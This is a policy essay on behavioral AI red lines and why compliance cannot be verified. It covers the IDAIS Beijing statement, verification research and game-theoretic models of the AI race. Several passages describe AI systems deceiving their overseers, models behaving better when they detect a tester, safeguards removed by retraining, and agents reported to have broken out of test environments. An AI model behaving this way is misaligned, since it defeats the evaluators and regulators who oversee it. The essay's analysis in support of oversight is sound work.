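# The case for and against AI red lines that cannot be verified

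## What is a behavioral AI red line, and why is compliance so hard to check?

An AI red line is a proposed limit on artificial intelligence that allows no exceptions. Some red lines cover what people do with AI, but a behavioral red line states what an AI system itself must never do. It does not specify which chips, data or procedures the system's makers may use. For example, a behavioral red line might ban a system from copying itself without permission or helping someone design a biological weapon. Since 2024, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have urged governments to include such bans in an international agreement.

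Governments tend to want verification before they give up something a rival might keep. Verification is a process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement, usually by making violations likely to be detected. No such process exists yet between rival states for the behavior of AI systems, so these red lines are unverifiable. People disagree about whether governments should agree on them anyway. An unverifiable rule might still shape expectations, provide text for national laws, and give governments something to coordinate around after an accident. It might also create false assurance (confidence in another party's compliance that exceeds the evidence) or lead to accusations that nobody can settle.

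### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

The list that later proposals keep coming back to dates from March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or the Beijing statement for short, came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers. It contains five lines:

- An AI system must not be capable of copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".
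- It must not act "to unduly increase its power and influence".
- It must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- It must not be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- It must not be "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

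The scientists offered the list as "an international coordination mechanism" and expected to add to it. They paired it with a roadmap under which governments would register the largest models and training runs, and access to world markets would depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. Developers would have to use "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" to show that their systems stay inside the lines. The scientists also wanted ways to test for compliance in place before any system came close to crossing a line.

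Eighteen months later, on September 22, 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations had signed by the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organizers leave the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats, but they believe any treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. For verification, they suggest something modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

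The Global Call's signatures don't count as support for an unverifiable ban, because its organizers treat verification as a pillar. Anyone who argues for agreeing on behavioral red lines before they can be checked has to show that the agreement would still do some good. The organizers' examples of behavioral lines cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that nobody can switch off. The organizers don't explain why they left out deceiving overseers, which is the last of the five Beijing lines and arguably the hardest to check.

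### Uses and behaviors

A use red line is a prohibition on what people or states may do with AI, such as handing it the decision to launch nuclear weapons. *AI red lines*, a March 2025 World Economic Forum article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, uses surveillance to show how behavioral red lines differ. A use rule restricts how people may use AI-based video monitoring, while a behavioral rule forbids an AI agent to spy through webcams even when spying would help it fulfill a legitimate request. Russell and his co-authors expect use rules to be enforced mostly through penalties after misuse, and behavioral rules through a mix of penalties and pre-release design requirements.

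Use lines and behavioral lines overlap. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the Call, lists impersonating a human being under both headings. Several of the Call's behavioral examples ban the "deployment" or "release" of a dangerous system, which are things people do. It may be more useful to distinguish the two by what evidence would settle a dispute. A dispute over a use line requires evidence about people, such as an order, a contract, or a chain of command, while a dispute over a behavioral line requires evidence about how a system would respond to inputs that perhaps nobody has tried.

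Russell thinks behavioral red lines are better than the alternative, even though they are an awkward basis for a rule. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports the explanation he gave journalists in Hong Kong. General-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what it means for it to be safe, but people can write down a few things they definitely do not want. A government can then reasonably require developers to show that a system will not do those things before they release it. Russell and his co-authors also want compliance to take much more than adding a filter to a system's outputs, because the difficulty would push developers toward systems whose safety they can demonstrate.

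The supporters of the Call who wrote for the OECD site concede that, for many current language models, developers "probably" cannot demonstrate compliance. They reply with an analogy to nuclear power, where the regulator sets the tolerable failure rate by what the public needs, and an operator who cannot meet it may not run a plant. That is a fair answer within one country, where a developer without proof gets no license. But nobody issues licenses to rival governments, so a state that cannot prove its systems comply keeps running them. The Beijing scientists' plan to make market access conditional is an attempt to create something like an international license, but it depends on an audit, and therefore on what an auditor could actually see.

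### The wording on deception and on weapons

Four of the Beijing red lines prohibit AI systems from copying themselves, seeking power, helping with weapons or attacking networks. The fifth, on deception, prohibits a system from leading the people responsible for it to misjudge whether it would cross the other four. Breaking it therefore hides breaches of the others, and good results on those are weak evidence unless the system also obeys the deception line.

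A hypothetical example shows how much false assurance a test can give. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can give serious help with a weapon. The regulator has a test that catches 90 percent of the models that can, and never fails a harmless one. The model passes. If *q* is the probability before the test that the model is dangerous, and *d* is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model, the probability after a pass is *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*), or about 2.4 percent here. Now suppose the model can pass the test whatever its capabilities. Then *d* is zero and the probability is still 20 percent, but a regulator who doesn't know this will believe it has fallen to 2.4 percent.

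The wording of the Beijing line makes a breach hard to establish even in hindsight. To show that a system misled its overseers, somebody has to learn the truth about the system in another way and compare it with what the overseers believed. A single misleading answer would not count, because the line applies only to systems that mislead "consistently". The line also covers only a system's deception of its "designers or regulators". It does not forbid designers or regulators who understand their system well from misleading a foreign government about it, although a rival checking compliance from abroad has to worry about both kinds of deception.

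The weapons line has a different weakness. To "substantially increase" someone's ability to design a weapon is to raise it above some baseline, but the text does not specify one. The baseline could be a textbook, a search engine or last year's model. The increase also depends on the user, since a paragraph that adds nothing to what a trained virologist knows might be the missing piece for a chemist working outside their field. Russell and his co-authors acknowledge this problem in their own version of the line, noting that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define because effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The post on the OECD site narrows the wording to detailed, actionable assistance for an "unauthorized user", which helps with the definition but raises the question of who authorizes whom. The reference to existing treaties does not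 provide a means of checking either, since the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no standing inspection system.

Better drafting could fix some of this. Supporters of the Call suggest defining one zone of clearly acceptable behavior and another of clearly unacceptable behavior, then shrinking the gray area between them case by case. They think this would work better for self-replication than for power seeking, because copying is an identifiable act. But even if everyone interprets a red line the same way, a government may still be unable to check compliance because it doesn't know what is running in a rival's data centers.

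### What a check would have to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as tools or processes that increase one party's confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several checks. A "Verifier" has to confirm that the models and outputs a "Prover" declares were produced as declared, and that those models have the properties the rule requires. It also has to confirm that the known data centers are doing nothing undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A Prover who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is roughly as strong as that check.

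Violations of a behavioral red line that fails this standard can still be detected. An employee may talk, an official may defect, an intelligence agency may read an incriminating email, or a system may misbehave in public. AI misbehavior has already come to light without treaty inspectors. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards.

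The earlier formula can quantify the distinction if *d* now stands for the chance that a violation surfaces by any route. If *d* is 90 percent, a year in which no violation surfaces should lower a 20 percent suspicion to about 2.4 percent. If *d* is 10 percent, the same year lowers it only to about 18 percent. A violation can still surface in the second case, and the evidence may then be damning, but the absence of a known violation is only weak evidence of compliance. Behavioral red lines are unverifiable in this sense, and the problem is worse in practice than the arithmetic suggests because nobody knows what *d* is.

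### How behavior escapes inspection

Arms control has often relied on monitoring things that are large and hard to move. Training a frontier AI model still fits this pattern, since it takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and the buildings and power to run them. Baker and colleagues confine their study to activity on this scale, partly because it is practical to oversee. A forbidden behavior leaves no such physical signs. From outside the building, a conversation in which a model explains how to make a virus spread more easily looks the same as one about tax. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable knowledge of what computations other states run, so satellites and spies are of limited use. Small deployments could also hide within the margin of error of the sensors that Baker and colleagues propose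 attaching to chips, and they need so few people that a whistleblower is unlikely to be among them. Two of the techniques Baker and colleagues study, security features inside chips and taps on the traffic between chips, might one day work on small deployments, but neither is ready.

Even an inspector who could read everything a model wrote would face the dual-use problem, because the same output can serve permitted or prohibited purposes and reading it does not show which. For example, an explanation of how a pathogen evades immunity is useful for both vaccine research and a weapons program. Power seeking is ambiguous in the same way. An AI agent that acquires more computing power may be pursuing its user's harmless goal sensibly, and the supporters of the Call who discuss this example find that difficult to distinguish from prohibited power seeking. An inspector can weigh fissile material,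 but whether a model's answer crosses a red line may depend on the intentions of the person reading it.

An inspector can also test the model directly, by asking it for forbidden help rather than watching what it does for others. The Beijing lines on replication, cyberattack and deception prohibit an ability, so one successful test proves a breach, but no number of failed tests proves compliance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an evaluation establishes only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that fails a task may only have needed a better prompt or a better tool. The same paper distinguishes misuse by people from systems acting on their own against their makers' intentions, and warns that the risks of the latter might prove intractable to evaluate. By that reasoning, the weapons line is the more testable of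 the two examined above, and the deception line may not be testable at all.

Red lines that prohibit an action rather than an ability are hard to verify statistically. If 10,000 test conversations, drawn at random from real use, contain no violation, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to about 300 violations daily. People who want forbidden help also search hard for the phrasing that unlocks it, so the Call's supporters regard statistical error bounds as insufficient and want robust behavior for essentially all inputs, including hostile ones. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest operator might spot a foreign tester by the prompts or the internet address and return a better-behaved answer. They add that outsiders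 can't learn about systems that a state keeps to itself by probing public products.

Even a perfect test covers only one version of a model. Developers frequently retrain and adjust their models, and a little extra training can remove safeguards that took months to build. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a central difficulty when parties check one another's evaluations, because the model tested has to be the model in use. Secure hardware could partly solve the problem by confirming that the same code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) appear in both places, but it works less well against small changes. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily one covering 100 percent, because small-scale computing would be enough to break the stricter rule. A state could use the small share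 of training that goes unverified to turn a model that passes inspection into one that helps its weapons laboratory.

An inspector could close several of these gaps with deeper access to the weights, the training data, the logs and the staff, but governments and companies are least willing to give that access. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes a state less secure, or so the state believes. The idea comes from the study of arms control. Baker and colleagues cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2019 that arms control is rare largely because monitoring good enough to reassure a rival is often good enough to endanger the state that accepts it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later extended the argument to dual-use technology. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when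 military use is harder to tell from civilian use, and it reveals more when the technology is more deeply integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. Both problems seem to apply to AI. Giving inspectors access to a model's weights also carries a risk that letting them photograph a missile does not, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself.

The problem arises even without superpower rivalry. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models before their release, cannot legally compel companies to share them and relies on their goodwill. The MPs' report on AI safety listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of safety claims as gaps in British law. An unfriendly government would probably get even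 less access.

### What the verification studies of 2025 promise

AI agreements in general may still be verifiable. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues were fairly optimistic about this, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training across many small sites, that algorithms would improve fast, and that treaties might have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. They rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement at the time, and how well they could do so after five years of serious effort.

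| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

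The "Yes" in the fourth row, the one that matters for red lines, means only that states could come to verify that particular rules governed particular computations, using purpose-built hardware and a data center that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues say these rules must concern measurable properties of models, data and code. A treaty could require every frontier model to take a specified test for weapons assistance and stay below a specified score before wide release, and with enough engineering a rival could confirm that this had happened. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would not establish that the model will never help anyone build a weapon, and they leave writing good rules and improving the tests as unsolved problems outside their study.

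So the engineers hope to verify a procedure that stands in for the behavioral line. How well it does so depends on the tests, and Scher and Thiergart had already warned that many important properties of AI systems might be impossible to verify even with the security problems solved, because the science of evaluation was so young. A decent procedure seems imaginable for the weapons line. It is harder to imagine one for the deception line, since any score would depend on the behavior of the system whose honesty is in question.

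Verification can also rely on people. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose, three need no new technology: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart expect the first two to work well for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear, because it depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are. They are probably right to be cautious, particularly about behavioral red lines. An engineer can report that the company removed a safeguard or faked a test, but engineers can't report that a system has been deceiving them until at least one of them notices.

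The hardware layers would do more, but they will remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress, and nothing published by late 2026 suggests that the tests have caught up with the systems. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain they were. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has dependable evidence that these techniques will be good enough for much stronger systems. The passage is about keeping AI systems safe, but it also bears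 on inspecting a rival's systems, because the institute examines frontier models with the developers' cooperation, and a foreign inspector would start with the same techniques and less access.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles for an international discussion. One was independent verification. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), this means that experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, would check whether developers are managing their risks effectively. This would also be a check on what companies do, and it would need their consent or a law.

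As of early December 2026, the Global Call's deadline is weeks away. Harack and colleagues' answer of "Yes" assumes five years of serious effort, and Scher and Thiergart thought most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. Governments that adopted a behavioral red line by the end of the year would therefore do so without the verification that the Call proposed.

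## How can a rule that nobody can check still change behavior?

A government deciding whether to hold back its AI program has to guess what its rivals are doing, and a public red line may change that guess even if nobody can check compliance. Whether the government then changes its decision depends on how much it would gain by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can give rough estimates of this.

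### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how people coordinate without talking. Suppose a man loses his wife in a department store, with no plan for meeting. Each will go where they expect the other to go, so they need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such an option a focal point. He tested the idea with puzzles on a small and, by his own account, unscientific sample. When he asked people to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 out of 42 chose heads. When he asked them to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place or a time, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon.

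People coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads picked four different ones. A focal point can work even when it is unfair. Schelling changed some puzzles so that the players preferred different answers, and the player with the worse deal quite often accepted it, because he would have got nothing by going where the other did not expect him.

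Schelling thought that the same reasoning applied to rival governments, which can talk but often can't trust what they hear. His best-known example is poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule because it avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. A rule that allowed gas only to defenders might have been fairer, but each side would have had to guess which of many such rules the other had in mind. He concluded that tacit agreements need terms that are "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives". The distinction between atomic and other weapons held in Korea, and he doubted that any limit on the size of atomic weapons could have held.

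A limit that is a matter of degree is also weaker because a small step past it does not show how far a side will go. If two armies have an understanding to stay on their own sides of a strait, an attack across the water plainly ends it. When an army on land advances another mile, it is unclear whether the understanding has ended. Each side has a reason to respect even an arbitrary line, because if it broke, they might not find a new rule in time.

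Schelling argued only that his analysis shows where to look for the terms of such understandings, not that they are likely. The parties also need a motive to keep them. In a later passage, which the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces, he wrote that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, does not by itself explain why the armies held back. The protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and the threat of retaliation gave them a reason to keep it.

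### Is "no deception" as clear as "no gas"?

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports Schelling's preference for simple rules. It finds that complete bans on a weapon have usually lasted better than rules that allowed it in some circumstances. It also argues that "no AI" probably could not work like "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. A ban on AI systems that deceive their overseers looks more promising, because it prohibits one kind of conduct and sets no numerical limit.

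However, the word "consistently" makes the Beijing line a matter of degree. Even without that word, it would be unclear whether the ban covers a model that researchers trained to deceive so that they could study it, or a system that leaves an awkward detail out of a long report. Drafters could settle such cases in the definitions, as they did in the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, whose definitions contain complicated exceptions. The ban would still be worded as absolute, but governments would have to agree on the definitions.

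"No gas" has another advantage that better drafting can't give a rule against deception. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but the victims of a successful deception don't know they have been deceived. CNAS suggests regulating AI behavior that other states can see, such as how an uncrewed warship acts near other ships. It expects this approach to fail where they can't see the behavior, as with AI's role in nuclear command. Deception is another case where the approach would fail.

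In Schelling's examples, somebody decides to cross the line, so the other side learns what its rival intends. An AI system, however, might deceive its overseers against the wishes of the government responsible for it. A rival that found out would learn something about the system but little about whether that government had abandoned the agreement. Violations would be easier to interpret if the rule covered what people do, for example by forbidding anyone to keep a system running after finding that it deceives its overseers. Whether anyone had broken this rule would be a yes-or-no question, and an employee could leak the answer. But such a rule would not cover deception that the overseers never find, which is the kind the Beijing scientists had most reason to fear.

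A red line might become a focal point before any government accepts it. Schelling imagined a parachutist who remarks, before anyone expects to jump, that if he ever had to meet somebody on the ground he would head for the highest hill. If the plane then fails, his companion will probably go to the hill, even if he thought the idea was stupid, because it is the only proposal either of them has heard. If there were a second proposal, the hill would no longer be the obvious choice. Self-replication and weapons of mass destruction appear in both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, so red lines on those are better candidates for focal points than a red line on deception.

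### A game in which a declaration matters

Suppose two governments must each choose between restraining their AI programs and racing. The table gives the payoffs for one of them, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Each government does best by copying the other. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but if only one holds back, it gets nothing.

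Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. A government that estimates *p* at 0.5 will race, because restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. If a declared red line raises its estimate to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the government restrains. The declaration changes the decision without changing the payoffs or giving anyone a way to check compliance.

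This example slightly favors the declaration. If the declaration had raised the estimate only to 0.6, the government would still race, and a government that started at 0.8 would have shown restraint anyway. A declared line matters only if it raises some government's estimate past the threshold. Making the line public helps because it can become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, knows that the others know of it, and so on. Each government can then reason that its rival's estimate has probably risen too, which is another reason to expect restraint.

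If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is always more than the 4*p* that restraint is worth. At an estimate of 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 4.1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A declaration that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, or even to 1, therefore doesn't change what either side does.

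### When talk is credible

In the assurance game, a rival's declaration matters only if it gives the other side reason to revise its estimate of whether the rival will comply. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it requires no sacrifice, binds nobody and can't be checked. A bare promise to respect an unverifiable red line fits that description. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk is worthless and the view that it reliably leads people to a good outcome. They test whether a message is self-committing, meaning that the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what they said, and whether it is self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If someone tells a friend which restaurant she is heading for, her message passes both tests, because she wants company and would gain nothing by sending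 her friend to the wrong place.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. In the assurance game it is self-committing, because a government whose rival believes the promise and restrains gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. But it still isn't self-signaling, because a government that has already decided to race would make the same promise, since it gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races.

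The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk should achieve nothing in games like this. Farrell and Rabin discuss his argument using a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 9 each, two rabbit hunters get 7 each, and if only one player hunts stag, that player gets nothing while the rabbit hunter gets 8. Hunting stag therefore makes sense only if the probability that the partner will do the same is above 7/8. Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann has a point but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They note that antitrust law bars competing firms from discussing prices, which would make little sense if such talk never worked. They also cite experiments in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes treat it as an assurance game, cooperating when they expect the other player to. It's hard to know how far this evidence applies to governments that think their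 survival is at stake.

A promise is more reliable if breaking it carries a penalty. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe a public statement as a weak commitment device, since a government that goes back on it may lose credibility or face other social consequences. But it faces those consequences only if somebody notices the breach. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a government gains 1 by racing while its rival restrains. If one breach in ten is exposed, the penalty for an exposed breach must exceed 10 to outweigh that gain, while mutual restraint itself is worth only 4. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake.

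### Repetition and late discovery

Governments make decisions about AI repeatedly, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the lone racer's payoff is still 5, and both sides begin by restraining. If a government races in secret, its rival has a chance *q* of finding out in each round, and after a discovery both sides race forever. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round.

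Cheating for one round gains 1, the difference between 5 and 4. Discovery costs 2 in every later round, the difference between 4 and 2, and the value today of all those losses is 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint holds if *q* times that loss is at least 1:

*q* ≥ (1 − *δ*) / 2*δ*

A government that plans to cheat in every round faces the same threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss from discovery is 18, so the government will hold back if *q* is at least 1/18. At that rate, a cheat has a better than even chance of going undetected for ten rounds, but cheating still isn't worth the risk. Leaks, defectors and ordinary intelligence work might well provide that much detection. This is probably the best argument that an unverifiable rule can restrain a government that would like to break it.

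The red line also matters in this game, because the threat to race after discovering a breach works only if both sides know what counts as one. Repeated games also have many stable outcomes, including one in which both sides race from the start. An agreed line can show them which outcome to aim for, as the highest hill does for the parachutists.

With a discount factor of 0.5, however, the loss from discovery is worth only 2, and *q* must be at least 1/2. If the discount factor is below 1/3, even certain discovery doesn't deter cheating. A low discount factor may reflect impatience. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that the American presidential election cycle gives weight to short-term decisions. But the discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round, which may be the more important reading for AI. On that reading, the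 game lasts ten rounds on average with a factor of 0.9 and two with a factor of 0.5.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model AI development as a repeated game between two countries. In each round, both choose between normal and accelerated development. The game ends when one of them produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate after a breach, provided that they do better under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration in the meantime. As AGI becomes more likely, the prize for reaching it first matters more and the threat of retaliation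 matters less. Abraham and colleagues add that punishment works only if a country can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating.

If each round is a year, a government that expects the race to last a decade has a discount factor of about 0.9, and one that expects to win in two years has a discount factor of about 0.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that estimates of the time until AGI have shortened quickly, that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it is already here. The simple formula may even overstate how well late discovery deters cheating, since it assumes that the injured side can still punish the cheat, and a winner with a decisive lead might be beyond punishment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about monitoring. Discovering a forbidden training run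 after someone has finished and copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

The formula also assumes that every discovery is genuine. If a false alarm can set off the race, a higher *q* has drawbacks too, so the quality of the evidence matters as well as the chance of finding it.

### Which game is the AI race?

People who argue for racing usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma or something worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, quotes two versions of this argument and then disputes them. In the first, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable around superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and a country a few months behind might stay behind for good. The second appears in Hunter Ash's comparison of AI with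 nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but in the view Ash was disputing, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so the loser cannot retaliate. In repeated-game terms, both versions involve a large prize for the lone racer and very few rounds left.

The post replies that the winner might lose control of what it built. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, −*W* the value of losing to a rival that wins safely, −*D* the value of a disaster that ruins both sides, and *r* the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds, both get zero. Building alone is worth (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*, which is negative when *r* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, a government that is sure its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too, and the game is a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* puts the threshold at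 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

Those figures mark where an agreement becomes possible. They don't show that an unverifiable one would work, because at the crossover a government needs complete confidence in its rival before restraint pays. Extending the post's model gives the confidence required when disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good:

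| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 11% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

The last column partly supports Ash's worry. The post is right that the horror of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that horror does increase the confidence a government needs. A bare declaration might supply enough confidence in the lower rows of the table, but it almost certainly can't at 11 percent.

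Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, rivals also have a reason to attack before the project is finished, a loss of control is more likely and more damaging, and democracy in the winning country is under threat. So both sides should prefer mutual restraint by a wide margin, and the wider the margin, the less confident each needs to be that the other will restrain itself. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0. (Their table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these values, restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever the rival is more than 1/9 likely to restrain itself.

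In another, much less encouraging example, Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. The government treats a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold off only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could provide enough confidence, but their argument relies on enormous data centers being visible. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, and a behavioral red line is more like general arms control than a ban on a few giant construction projects.

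Several researchers treat it as an open question whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues find that it is one when the expected gain from accelerating alone is greater than the shared harm from the extra danger. When the gain is smaller, the race is a coordination game, and mutual restraint is one stable outcome. For example, suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, and being first is worth 8 units more than being second. The expected gain is 2 units, so mutual restraint can be stable if the shared harm is above 2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

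Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In the world of preemption both sides race, and in safe harmony both pause without needing reassurance. In the world of trust each pauses only if it expects the other to. In the world of subversion the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what superintelligence requires, their formulas produce the world of trust when a loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but less than about 8.9 times as bad. A smaller winner's advantage, 0.7 on their scale instead of 1, lowers these limits to about 0.8 and 5.9. A declared line can change the decision only in the world of trust, because in the other three at least one side has already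 decided what to do.

So the disagreement is mostly about how large and lasting the winner's advantage would be and how likely and severe a disaster would be, and nobody can measure either. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect countermeasures or espionage to erode any lead, which would make restraint easier to sustain. Daley, writing about monitoring, warns that a leader who expects a durable and decisive advantage has no incentive to take part, and that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A declaration must be equally unable to create one.

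Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the truth, and the evidence about those beliefs is mixed. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the loss of control seriously. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (in which 28 countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks), and the safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence of concern, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. But they also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believed this would find it hard to give up the chance of winning in return for a promise.

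Most of these models concern a pause or a slowdown in the whole race. A behavioral red line restricts less, and the temptation to break it varies from line to line. A government gains very little when a public chatbot helps strangers design pathogens, so it has good reason to forbid that whatever its rivals do. Nor does any government want its own systems to deceive it. It may be tempted to skip slow, expensive tests to release a system sooner, but it has less reason to do so if it expects its rivals to run them, which is roughly the assurance game. A red line on cyberattack is harder to keep, because armed forces want that ability. The ban on systems that improve themselves without human approval is harder still, because a government that expects self-improvement to bring a decisive lead would be giving up the lead it is racing to gain.

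## Have prohibitions without inspection restrained states before?

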